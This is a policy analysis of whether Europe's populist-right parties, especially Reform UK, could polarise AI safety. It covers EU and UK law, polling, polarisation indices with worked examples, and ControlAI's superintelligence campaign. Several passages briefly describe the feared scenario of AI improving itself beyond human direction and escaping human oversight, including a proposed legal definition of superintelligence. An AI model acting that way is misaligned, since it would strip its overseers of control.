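# Whether Europe's populist right could turn AI safety into a partisan issue

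## What it would mean for AI safety to become a partisan issue in Europe

AI safety is the work and rules meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In much of Europe, support for such rules has so far crossed party lines. The European Parliament adopted the EU's main AI law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In Britain, a Conservative government set up a public institute to test the most powerful models in 2023, and the Labour government elected the next year kept it under a slightly different name. Whether this agreement lasts depends in part on nationalist parties that have grown quickly and are best known for other causes, mainly migration.

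An issue is partisan when a person's party is a good guide to their view of it. The practical danger is that rules could be repealed when power changes hands. A party that sees a set of rules as its opponents' project has a reason to scrap them when it wins, and a company that expects this has a reason to wait rather than comply. How fast this could happen depends on the legal system. In Britain, a majority in Parliament can repeal any statute. Changing an EU law takes a proposal from the European Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and, usually, the consent of at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single national election can undo one. A hostile government can still act sooner in weaker ways, such as understaffing the national regulator or pressing in Brussels for delay.

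Political scientists distinguish salience from polarisation, though the word "partisan" is often used for both. Salience is how much attention a party or the public gives an issue, whatever position it takes. Polarisation is how far apart the parties' positions are, weighted by party size. A party that wants every AI rule abolished adds little to polarisation if it has 3% of the vote, but a great deal if it has a quarter. Everyone may talk about an issue and agree on it, or parties may disagree sharply about an issue that gets almost no attention. British journalists, at least, have begun to look for party divisions on AI. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) appeared on 4 December, days after the prime minister had warned about losing control of the technology.

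### Frontier AI, AI safety and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and discussing a diagnosis, while a specialised model might only read X-rays. Models that were at the frontier in 2023 are now far behind it. Most frontier companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a European rule on frontier AI mainly affects foreign firms. This also ties the subject to digital sovereignty, a country's or Europe's ability to run its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments. Concern about that dependence grew in 2026. The Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model, caused "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, according to Manthorpe in *Andy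 Burnham's AI Question*.

AI safety deals with misuse (such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid), accidents, and loss of human control over systems that act on their own. Typical measures include testing a model before release, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. Discrimination in hiring, copyright, job losses and false news are separate subjects, though politicians often raise them alongside AI safety. The distinction is awkward but useful, because a party leader can denounce chatbots for corrupting children without taking a position on whether frontier models need testing.

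Superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. The main fear is that people would lose control of it, especially if AI improves itself faster than they can supervise. Until recently, this was a concern of specialists. *Burnham* (Self, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He asked other countries to agree that humans must always keep control.

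### Safety rules and speech rules

Four pieces of law supply most of the vocabulary for European arguments about AI, and two of them are mainly about something else.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires documentation and human oversight for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment or border control. A separate chapter, which began to apply in August 2025, covers the makers of general-purpose models. All of them must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Makers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes a model has this status once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). These companies must test their models, including by deliberate attack, assess and reduce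 the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Fines for model makers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This chapter is the closest thing the EU has to an AI safety law, but it is a small part of the Act, and a party can strongly oppose the rest without having a view on it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify and delay parts of EU digital law. Under the Commission's original text, the duties for high-risk uses, due in August 2026, would start as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The text also loosened some data protection rules, but it left the systemic-risk duties on model makers substantially unchanged, so a vote for the package is not a vote against AI safety. Nor is the wish to lighten digital regulation unique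 to the populist right, since the proposal came from a Commission led by a Christian Democrat, Ursula von der Leyen.

The other two laws are platform speech rules, which govern harmful or illegal online content. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online services to act on reports of illegal content and to give users reasons for removing their posts. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce wider risks, including risks to elections, or face fines of up to 6% of turnover. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms and search engines to tackle illegal material and to keep pornography and self-harm content away from children, which in practice has meant age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Critics on the right call both laws censorship.

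The two pairs are easy to confuse, partly because the AI Act and the Digital Services Act both use the phrase "systemic risk". In the AI Act it refers to what a very capable model could do, and in the Digital Services Act to what a very large platform does to public life. Some products also blur the distinction. When Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised images of real people around the turn of 2026, Ofcom and the Commission opened investigations under the speech laws, not under any law on frontier AI. So a politician who attacks "AI censorship" may well be talking about the Digital Services Act, and it would be a mistake to count that as opposition to AI safety.

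Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act's chapter on models. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) found in October that the government presents itself as a world leader on regulating AI while struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A future British government would therefore have little to repeal. Partisanship would instead determine whether a bill is introduced at all and who votes for it.

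### The parties

"Populist right" here means nationalist parties that set "the people" against an elite. The label is contested: many of these parties prefer to call themselves conservative or patriotic, and writers apply "far right", "radical right" and "populist" to overlapping lists of parties. *Rise to the challengers* (Cliffe, Coratella and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the parties it covers "challengers" and includes left-wing parties among them.

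They are large under any of these names. Novinky's *Krajní pravici už podporuje téměř čtvrtina evropských voličů* reports on a study that found that nearly a quarter of European voters now support the far right, almost five times the level of thirty years ago. The study was done for the PopuList project, on which more than 150 political scientists from 31 countries worked.

In Germany, the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) had 27% support in a poll of 1,426 eligible voters for the broadcaster ARD at the start of December 2026, as fuldainfo's *Infratest* (2026) reported. That put it seven points ahead of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats. The AfD had won 20.8% in the February 2025 federal election, which an overview in Fortune described as a doubling of its score. In September 2026 it won 39 seats in Saxony-Anhalt's state parliament, as many as four established parties combined,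 according to *德国选择党大胜之后，极右翼成欧洲新常态* (2026) from the Chinese-language news site 凤凰网.

In France, Marine Le Pen of the Rassemblement National (RN) leads the polls for the presidential election of April 2027. RTL's *Présidentielle 2027 : le duel Le Pen-Mélenchon se confirme pour le second tour* (2026) gave her between 31% and 33% in the first round. Sondagio's *Sondages présidentielle 2027* (2026) gave her an average of 33.9% across seven polling institutes, about fifteen points ahead of the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon. France elects its president in two rounds, so a first-round lead of that size would not be enough to win her the presidency.

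Italy is the large country where such a party already governs. Giorgia Meloni of Fratelli d'Italia leads a coalition with the Lega and the centre-right Forza Italia, and has become Italy's longest-serving premier since the war (McFall, 2026, *Map shows where right holds power across Europe*). A poll of 1 December put Fratelli d'Italia at 28.5% and the Democratic Party at 20%, but the governing coalition led the opposition alliance by only 44.6% to 44% (Loria, 2026, *Sondaggio politici, Fratelli d'Italia cresce e il Campo Largo tallona il centrodestra*).

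Reform UK, led by Nigel Farage, has by contrast lost its lead in the polls. It took just over 14% of the vote and five seats in 2024, and by June 2026 it had led the polls for a year, which no party other than the Conservatives or Labour had done before, according to Curtice, Morton and Swan (2026), in *Who supports Reform?*. Opinium's *Voting intention* (2026) had Labour seven points ahead of Reform in early November, and YouGov's *Voting intention, 29-30 November 2026* (2026) put Labour on 25%, with Reform and the Conservatives level on 22%. Accounts from the first half of the year that treat Farage as the next prime minister therefore deserve less weight.

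Spain may be next to bring such a party into national government. In the snap election of late November, the conservative People's Party won 132 seats and Vox won 52, together more than the 176 needed for a majority. McFall expected the two to negotiate a coalition.

| Party | Country | National role, early December 2026 | Group in the European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | Germany | Opposition | Europe of Sovereign Nations |
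| RN | France | Opposition | Patriots for Europe |
| Fratelli d'Italia | Italy | Leads the government | European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) |
| Lega | Italy | Junior partner | Patriots for Europe |
| Reform UK | Britain | Opposition | None, as Britain has left the EU |
| Vox | Spain | Possible coalition partner | Patriots for Europe |
| ANO | Czech Republic | Leads the government | Patriots for Europe |
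| Freedom and Direct Democracy | Czech Republic | Junior partner | Europe of Sovereign Nations |
| Finns Party | Finland | Junior partner | ECR |

Cliffe and colleagues noted that the Patriots and the ECR were the third- and fourth-largest groups in the Parliament after the 2024 election. Europe of Sovereign Nations, which formed around the AfD, was the smallest. The AfD, the RN and Fratelli d'Italia sit in three different groups, which is one reason not to treat them as a bloc. Groups also cannot force their members to follow the group line. Roll-call votes, in which the Parliament records each member's choice by name, show how individuals voted.

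The instincts these parties share count against both the regulator and American technology companies, so they don't determine which side the parties would take. Cliffe and colleagues found the parties sceptical of European integration and inclined to defy the establishment on climate and trade, which would suggest hostility to a law like the AI Act. But they also found that most have an anti-American tradition, and suggested that Washington's aggressive support for American technology firms could alienate its would-be allies in Europe.

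### Two paths, and three ways of taking neither

Both instincts have American counterparts. On returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and that December he signed an order directing federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom Trump made his adviser on AI, backed this policy, arguing that regulation would hand the lead to China. The American right never fully agreed, so a European party that wants to follow it on AI must choose which faction to follow. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a clause meant to stop states from regulating AI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, then joined a Democrat in proposing compulsory federal evaluation of the most advanced systems before release. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed a public call to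 prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The administration itself has sometimes intervened, as it did over Fable.

On the deregulatory path, a party opposes AI safety rules as a threat to growth, freedom or national power, as the Trump administration has done. It typically claims that Brussels (or Whitehall) regulates what others invent, that compliance costs crush small national firms while American giants can afford the lawyers, and that "safety" is a pretext for controlling what people may say and read. The last claim is easy for a party to adopt because it extends an existing dispute over speech, which already has supporters and slogans. The party would demand that the AI Act be repealed or suspended and that obstacles to building data centres be removed.

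On the tech-sceptic path, a party attacks AI companies and demands limits in the name of workers, families, communities or the nation. The elite it opposes is a handful of foreign billionaires, whom it accuses of replacing workers without anyone's consent, exposing children to machines that pose as friends, and taking land and electricity from towns that get few jobs in return. People who aren't nationalists can make the same case. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, urged a Labour government to act against "overseas billionaires" whose promises offered British workers nothing, and thought an AI bill could win over both Reform and Green voters.

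The two paths would affect AI safety differently. A large party on the deregulatory path polarises the issue directly by opposing what the others support. The effect of a tech-sceptic party largely depends on what it asks for and how its rivals respond. If it backs testing of frontier models, even for its own reasons, the coalition for safety rules grows. If it wants a ban that no other party will accept, or if liberals and social democrats begin to avoid the cause because Farage or Le Pen has taken it up, the issue also becomes partisan, but with the populist right on the side of restriction. A party can also be loudly tech-sceptic about jobs and children without caring about AI safety in the strict sense.

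Several parties may take neither path. Indifference is the easiest outcome to overlook because it leaves little evidence, and that evidence can mislead. For example, a party that votes against most EU legislation on principle will also vote against AI legislation, without having thought about AI. Other parties may be split, with their economic liberals and donors opposing their protectionists, or their members in Brussels disagreeing with the leadership at home. Parties of the kind Cliffe and colleagues described, which are drawn to Trump but wary of America and unwilling to choose between the two, are obvious candidates for such a split.

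The remaining outcome is that a party joins the existing consensus, as Fratelli d'Italia did on Ukraine. Cliffe and colleagues write that it won respectability in Europe by emphatically backing Ukraine, while several of its counterparts elsewhere remained sympathetic to Moscow. Fratelli d'Italia already favoured NATO because of its post-fascist roots, so this was easier for it than it would have been for the RN or the AfD. A party of government that wanted to look responsible about AI could do the same, and it would have to disown very little unless it had already told its voters that the rules were a plot against them.

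## How to establish where a party stands on AI

A single remark about AI can fit several of these outcomes, so establishing a party's position means separating the questions that politicians conflate, weighing the evidence on each, and then comparing the party with its rivals.

### Six separate questions

| Question | What to find out | Easily mistaken for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety rules | Should makers of the most capable models have to test them, report serious incidents and guard them against theft? | Complaints about "the AI Act" in general |
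| General AI regulation | Should the law limit how employers, banks or police forces use AI? | A call to ban superintelligence |
| Platform speech rules | Should online services have to remove or restrict content? | Anger at a chatbot's political bias |
| Data centres | Where should companies build them, if at all, and who pays for the electricity? | One councillor's objection to one site |
| Dependence on foreign technology | Should the state keep buying from American and Chinese suppliers or pay for alternatives? | Attacks on a particular billionaire |
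| Jobs | Should the state slow automation, tax it or compensate the people it displaces? | A wish to replace migrant workers with machines |

A party can answer these questions in any combination. It could want compulsory tests for frontier models, repeal of the Online Safety Act and a data centre in every county without contradicting itself. A label such as "pro-market on AI" therefore hides important differences, and so does a count of the parties that "want AI regulated". Tucker (2024), in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, compared the manifestos for that year's British election. Labour promised binding regulation for the companies with the most powerful models, while the Greens wanted to keep AI from harming working life. Both wanted regulation, but only Labour's pledge concerned frontier safety. Work is a large enough subject that Gent (2024), in *Manifesto Review*,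 surveyed the parties' plans on AI and employment separately.

For each question, researchers need only record whether the party favours restriction, opposes it, is divided or is silent. Silence is also a finding, and probably the most common one on frontier safety.

### Ranking the evidence

The more a party risks or gives up by saying or doing something, the more clearly it shows where the party stands. The evidence therefore ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest: acts in government, roll-call votes, tabled motions, manifestos, leaders' speeches and remarks by individual members.

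Acts in government include laws, budgets, appointments and ministers' votes in the Council of the EU. They show what a party does when it has to make decisions and fund them, but not what it would do alone, because coalition partners have a say and EU law already settles some matters. For instance, every member state has to name authorities to enforce the AI Act, so the number of staff a government gives them is better evidence of where a party stands than the fact that it named them.

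Roll-call votes put each member on record, which makes them the best evidence on parties that have never governed. But a final vote covers the whole text, so a member who dislikes one chapter may reject a law while approving of the rest. Votes on amendments would often be more informative. The European Parliament always records the final vote on a law by name, but it records a vote on an amendment only if a political group or enough members ask, and groups sometimes ask mainly to embarrass their opponents.

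A party may vote against an EU law partly because it opposes the EU itself. The AfD's group is the clearest case. *The Creeping Integration of Far-right Parties in Europe*, a paper from the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP, describes the group's role in the European Parliament as one of "fundamental opposition". As an invented example, a party might vote against 80% of EU bills whatever they contain, and against an AI safety bill 95% of the time if it were hostile to such rules. An observer who thought hostility and indifference equally likely should, after a vote against, raise the chance of hostility only from 50% to 54%. A vote in favour would be rarer but stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 20%. Without such a vote, the observer has to find out whether the party tried to weaken the duties on model makers by amendment, what reasons its members gave, and how it votes on similar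 rules at home, where the EU is not involved.

Motions show initiative, since a party has to take the time to draft one, and the parliamentary group has usually approved the wording. They require little else. An opposition party knows that its motion will fail and can ask for things it would never do in office.

Manifestos commit the whole party, and rival parties publish theirs at about the same time, which makes them easy to compare. But they go out of date quickly, and it is hard to tell what an omission means. Tucker found no pledge on AI in the 2024 manifestos of Reform UK or Plaid Cymru, the left-wing Welsh nationalists. The omission doesn't show that Reform opposes AI safety rules, any more than it shows that Plaid Cymru does.

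Leaders' speeches are more recent than manifestos, and in parties built around one person they may be the closest thing to a policy. But leaders tailor them to their audience, and the same leader may praise AI to investors and denounce it to lorry drivers. Remarks by individual members are the weakest evidence. They can be an early sign of a shift, but they deserve weight only once the leader repeats them or the group votes accordingly.

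The ranking by weight does not account for how old the evidence is. A leader's speech from last month can outweigh a vote from 2024, especially if the party has since changed its leader, entered government or doubled in size. When strong old evidence conflicts with weak new evidence, recording the party as "divided" or "moving" is more accurate than assigning it either position.

### Measuring attention

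Hutter and Grande designed an index for a similar problem, the spread of party conflict over European integration. Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the national electoral arena*, applied it to election campaigns in five countries. The formula is:

politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

Actor expansion is the extent to which people outside the government join the argument. In a later application, *Game Changers* (Hutter, 2025) used newspapers to measure salience, actor expansion and polarisation. Salience was the average number of articles per sampled day. Actor expansion was the share of statements by opposition leaders, ordinary members of parliament, campaign groups and others without executive office. Polarisation was the distance between the positions people took, on a scale from 0 to 1. For election campaigns, *Methodological Appendix* (Hutter,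 Grande and Kriesi, 2016) instead measured salience as a share of all coded political statements, because raw totals are hard to compare between countries.

Because the formula multiplies by salience, an issue that nobody discusses scores zero however far apart the parties are. Brexit scored 2.47 × (0.71 + 0.18), or about 2.2, the highest of the 87 national debates in Hutter's data. Sweden's 2003 debate about adopting the euro was twice as polarised, at 0.38, but got a fifth of the attention and scored 0.61.

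Attention to an issue can also surge while parties' positions barely change. In the twelve debates that ended in a referendum, Hutter found that average salience rose from 0.72 before the campaign to 3.40 during it. Average polarisation rose from 0.19 to 0.26, and only five of the twelve debates became more polarised. Nothing is likely to force AI on the public the way a referendum forces its subject, so any surge in attention to AI will be smaller. Still, a month of headlines about AI is poor evidence that parties are dividing over it.

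In their earlier study, Hutter and Grande found that Europe became politicised by two routes, one dominated by radical right populists and the other by conflict between mainstream parties in government and opposition. Someone who watches only Reform UK could therefore miss a quarrel over AI between Labour and the Conservatives.

### Measuring distance

The political scientist Russell Dalton published the usual measure of distance between parties in 2008. Hanretty (2022), in *Party system polarization and the effective number of parties*, gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is:

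polarisation = √( Σ vᵢ × ((pᵢ − p̄) / 5)² )

Here vᵢ is a party's vote share, pᵢ is its position on a scale from 0 to 10, and p̄ is the average position, weighted by vote share. The index divides each party's distance from the average by 5 (half the scale), squares the result and multiplies it by the party's vote share. It then adds up these values for all parties and takes the square root, which gives a rescaled weighted standard deviation.

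The polarization index should be calculated with vote shares in percent, as in Dalton's *Party System Polarization Index for CSES Modules 1-4* (2017). It then runs from 0, when all parties hold the same position, to 10, when they split evenly between the two ends. With shares as fractions, it could never exceed 1. *Ideological Polarization and Far-Right Parties in Europe*, by Dalton and Berning, omits the square root from the formula, apparently by mistake, since its German figures come out about right only when the root is included.

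In this invented example, four parties, A to D, have 30%, 30%, 25% and 15% of the vote. The scale for positions on binding rules for frontier AI runs from 0 (the state should impose none) to 10 (no company may release a frontier model without a licence).

| Invented case | A (30%) | B (30%) | C (25%) | D (15%) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement | 7 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 1.47 |
| B turns against the rules | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 5.51 |
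| B demands much stricter rules | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 2.32 |
| B demands stricter rules, A and C retreat | 4 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 4.69 |

In the first case the weighted average is 6.6. The squared distances, multiplied by the vote shares, are 4.8, 10.8, 9 and 29.4, which add up to 54. Dividing by 25 (the square of 5) gives 2.16, whose square root is 1.47.

Dalton and Berning calculated an average polarization score of 4.11 on cultural issues for fourteen West European countries in 2019, ranging from 1.52 in Ireland to 6.02 in Greece. The deregulatory turn in the second row would thus take a country from about Ireland's level of polarization to nearly that of Greece. The comparison is loose because their scores average five cultural issues, and averaging tends to pull parties towards the middle.

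If party B takes the tech-sceptic path instead, the index rises by less than one point. The party may get a lot of news coverage by talking about lost jobs and foreign billionaires, but it has moved further in a direction its rivals already favoured. This path therefore raises attention to AI more than it increases the distance between parties, unless the others react by moving away. In the last row, A and C do so, and the index more than triples from its starting value. The outcome also depends on where the parties start, since a party that demands strict rules is already an outlier if the main parties prefer light ones.

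If D, with half of B's vote, had turned against the rules while B stayed at 6, the index would have been 3.92. The index can also rise when a party at the edge gains votes without changing its position. *Party system ideological polarization in Western Europe* (Emanuele and Marino, 2024) applies the index to the left-right positions of parties in twenty countries since 1945. Polarisation rose in the 2010s, but the main centre-left and centre-right parties were no further apart than in the decades after the war. Voters had moved from them to challengers that had always been at the edges. A party's forgotten line on AI could likewise become important if the party grows, so it is worth recalculating the index with current poll shares as well as the last election result.

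### Where the positions come from

The index needs a number for every party, and for AI safety the usual sources of such numbers are weak.

Expert surveys ask academics to place each party's leadership on a set of scales. The best known, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, had between 6 and 22 experts per country in 2014. Dalton and Berning warn that academics, who are mostly liberal, may see radical right parties as more extreme than they are. An expert who has never heard a party mention frontier models will also probably guess its position on AI from its views on markets or the EU. Whether competition over AI follows such existing lines of conflict is an open question, which Koenig (2025) takes up in *AI in party competition*. These guesses cannot help answer it because they assume that it does.

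The surveys are also years apart. Emanuele and Marino's *Dataset of ideological polarization in Western Europe* (CISE, 2024) assigns each election the scores from the nearest survey, so one 1982 survey covers every election from 1945 to 1987. The justification is that parties rarely change position. That is reasonable for left and right, but much less so for AI, on which many parties are only now taking a position.

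Manifesto coding has the advantage of using the party's own words. The Manifesto Project, the largest collection, splits each text into short statements and assigns them to categories. Its left-right score is the percentage of right-wing statements minus the percentage of left-wing ones, and Hanretty notes the criticism that this method pulls parties' scores towards the centre. The main problem for AI is that manifestos contain so few statements about it that a score can change sign if one statement is coded differently. Tucker found almost nothing on AI in the British manifestos of 2019. *New Issue, Old Topics*, a study of the 2024 European election, used manifestos from Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland and interviews with members of the European Parliament, and concluded that AI was not a prominent campaign issue.

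Reading the texts is therefore better than scoring them automatically, and it is feasible because they are short. *AI governance in the spotlight* did this for every Dutch party's manifesto in 2023. If two people score the parties separately using the six questions, they will at least discover where they disagree.

Parties that say nothing about AI are hard to score. Giving them a 5 would present them as centrist without evidence, and leaving them out makes the party system look more settled than it is. CISE advises caution whenever the parties with known positions have less than 90% of the vote, which is a sensible threshold for AI too. On manifestos alone, Britain's 2024 election falls below it, because Reform UK won over 14% of the vote and made no pledge on AI.

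## Reform UK

Reform UK's 2024 manifesto had no pledge on AI. The party has since said a good deal about online speech, using AI to shrink the civil service, and investing in British technology. It appears to have no policy on safety rules for frontier models.

The technology and finance section of Cavendish's *What do Reform UK think?*, a policy tracker that a consultancy runs for businesses, lists repeal of the Online Safety Act, support for cryptocurrencies and a state fund that would invest in AI. It lists no position on frontier safety or on AI regulation in general. This is good evidence that Reform does not advertise a policy on frontier safety, but weak evidence of what its politicians think, because such a tracker could easily miss a remark in an interview.

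### The promise to repeal the Online Safety Act

Nigel Farage and Zia Yusuf promised in July 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, days after its main child-protection duties took effect. Yusuf, a technology entrepreneur who was then running Reform's drive to find waste in local councils, argued that the Act let the state suppress lawful opinion in the name of protecting children. He also said it would not protect them, because they could get round the age checks with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Farage admitted he had no perfect alternative, but said Reform had access to better technical minds than the government did. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology secretary, replied that Farage was siding with people like the sex offender Jimmy Savile.

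Reform has kept this pledge while changing others, so it probably reflects a real commitment. Cavendish's tracker lists full repeal alongside the slogan "Police the streets, not the tweets". It also lists both scrapping and reinstating the two-child limit on benefits, because the party reversed itself. According to Newsio, Farage described the tax cuts in the 2024 manifesto as "only ever aspirations" in November 2025.

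Reform UK's commitment to repeal the Online Safety Act is about speech, and the Act has little to do with frontier safety. It does cover some chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share what they generate, so repeal would free them from its duties on illegal content. Repeal would not affect the testing of frontier models, which companies in Britain do voluntarily.

Reform's accusation that the Online Safety Act is censorship matters more for AI safety than the Act itself, because the party could make the same accusation against an AI safety bill, especially one that gave new powers to Ofcom, which enforces the Act. The accusation would be much harder to make against a bill that only required companies to test whether their models could help make weapons.

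### Danny Kruger's plans for AI in government

Danny Kruger, who left the Conservatives for Reform in September 2025, heads the party's preparations for government. *Storm and Sunshine* (Kruger, 2025) names three ways to make government smaller and cheaper: cutting waste, raising productivity (partly through "the ambitious use of AI"), and leaving more to business and civil society. The paper is about the first. Its proposals would remove around 68,500 full-time posts, or 13% of the civil service, and save £5.2 billion a year. The 68,500 figure is therefore not an estimate of how many officials AI would replace, and any savings from AI would be additional.

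Kruger's May 2026 essay, *Fixing the Centre*, would abolish the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of ministries, and the post of Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior official. A new Department of the Civil Service would cut the headcount, promote the use of AI and improve terms for the remaining officials. Martin Stanley, a former official who writes as ukcivilservant, noted in his own piece, *'Fixing the Centre'*, that the essay did not appear to be official party policy. It therefore deserves less weight than a manifesto, but more than most essays by a single MP, because Farage has given Kruger the job of planning for office.

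Kruger made the same case at Reform's conference in September 2026. According to Government Transformation's *Apres moi, le deluge*, he said that automation and AI would allow "radical reductions in the size of the Civil Service" without cuts to frontline services. The plan is to automate routine clerical and analytical work and run smaller teams with fewer layers of management. Asked whether the state would have to buy back the lost capacity from a few suppliers, Kruger called this a legitimate challenge. He said that Reform did not want to replace the big state with big business, and that he would like many more "British, sovereign technology firms".

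Other parties also want more AI in government. Tucker found that the Conservatives promised in 2024 to double the number of civil servants with AI skills, and that both they and Labour promoted AI in healthcare. Reform differs mainly in the size of the cuts it wants.

Those cuts could affect AI safety even if nobody decided to oppose it. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, is part of the technology ministry. Kruger's model would remove half of all policy posts across Whitehall, along with some digital and engineering posts. But Government Transformation reports that he also wants better pay for specialists and more recruitment from outside, which would help the institute compete with AI companies for staff. The overall effect on the institute would depend on whether ministers saw its work as expert or bureaucratic.

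### Investment, energy and digital identity

Reform's economic policy treats AI as an industry to attract. Cavendish's tracker lists a proposed £500 billion British Sovereign Wealth Fund, built partly from local government pension schemes, that would invest in data, AI, defence technology, energy and infrastructure. It associates the plan with Richard Tice, the deputy leader, who it says wants an activist state that backs strategic technologies. Robert Jenrick, a former Conservative minister who now speaks for Reform on the economy, has emphasised spending restraint more than Tice has. In November 2025, Farage promised to lead the most pro-business government of modern times, Newsio reported.

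Tice argues that growth depends on cheap and abundant energy. Reform would extract more oil and gas, build small nuclear reactors and abandon net zero. Data centre owners might welcome this because they need a great deal of electricity, but the tracker lists no national policy on where to build data centres or who should pay to connect them to the grid. Reform's plan to give selected developers more automatic planning permission could also conflict with Kruger's wish to move political power down to counties, towns and parishes, where objections to a particular site usually begin.

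Farage opposed the digital ID scheme that Keir Starmer's government announced in September 2025, saying that it would not stop illegal immigration and that the state would use it to control and penalise everyone else. This suspicion of how officials use technology could lead to support for limits on the use of AI by police or welfare offices, but it implies nothing about limits on the companies that develop AI.

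The record on jobs covers only the public sector, where Kruger wants to automate work that officials do now. The tracker lists no policy for slowing or taxing automation in private firms, or for compensating the people it displaces.

### ControlAI's campaign and the superintelligence bill

British MPs have had several opportunities to take a position on superintelligence, thanks largely to ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban its development. ControlAI began systematically briefing British lawmakers in late 2024. About three staff, starting with no parliamentary contacts, held more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed a statement after meeting them. These figures come from lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI and acknowledge the conflict of interest.

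By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In it, they note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They describe superintelligent systems as a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. The statement contains no call for a ban, so a signature is evidence of support for rules on frontier AI, but not necessarily for ControlAI's whole programme.

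In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The amendment would also define superintelligence in British law. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the definition covers AI that could compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored the amendment, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. Sobel promoted it with an article arguing that Britain was not sovereign without an AI kill switch, an argument that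 a nationalist party could adopt almost unchanged.

Sobel went further in September by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, once head of the civil service. John McDonnell from the Labour left, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, all signed. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

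The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. Bills like Sobel's, which backbenchers introduce with a short speech, are debated after those of MPs who won places in an annual ballot. If time runs out, a single shout of "object" stops them, and the official record does not name the objector. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help. The bill's supporters are therefore a better measure of MPs' opinion than its progress.

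None of these accounts identifies a supporter as a member of Reform. Stan mentions Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP signatories "among others", and the sponsors of the March amendment came from three other parties. This does not show that Reform MPs are opposed, because the party has so few of them. It had eight at the end of January 2026, and about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, had signed ControlAI's statement by May. If Reform MPs were as likely to sign as any others, there would still be a 55% chance that none of them had. For the amendment, which had only eleven sponsors, the chance would be nearly 90%. These figures assume that each MP decides independently, which is a generous assumption for a small party with a dominant leader. If Reform MPs tend to decide together, the absence of their names would be even weaker evidence of their individual views.

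The campaign shows that frontier rules have support on both the left and the right of Parliament. It has had less influence on ministers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham adopted part of what the September letter had asked for. The prime minister told the Commons liaison committee that Britain would put AI at the top of its G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

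- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The guardrails are closer to the AI Act's duties on the makers of frontier models than to Sobel's bill. They contain no prohibition. In the statement, the government asks companies to be transparent and offers them evaluations, but it announces no law to compel either. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, and the government pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models and for cyber defence.

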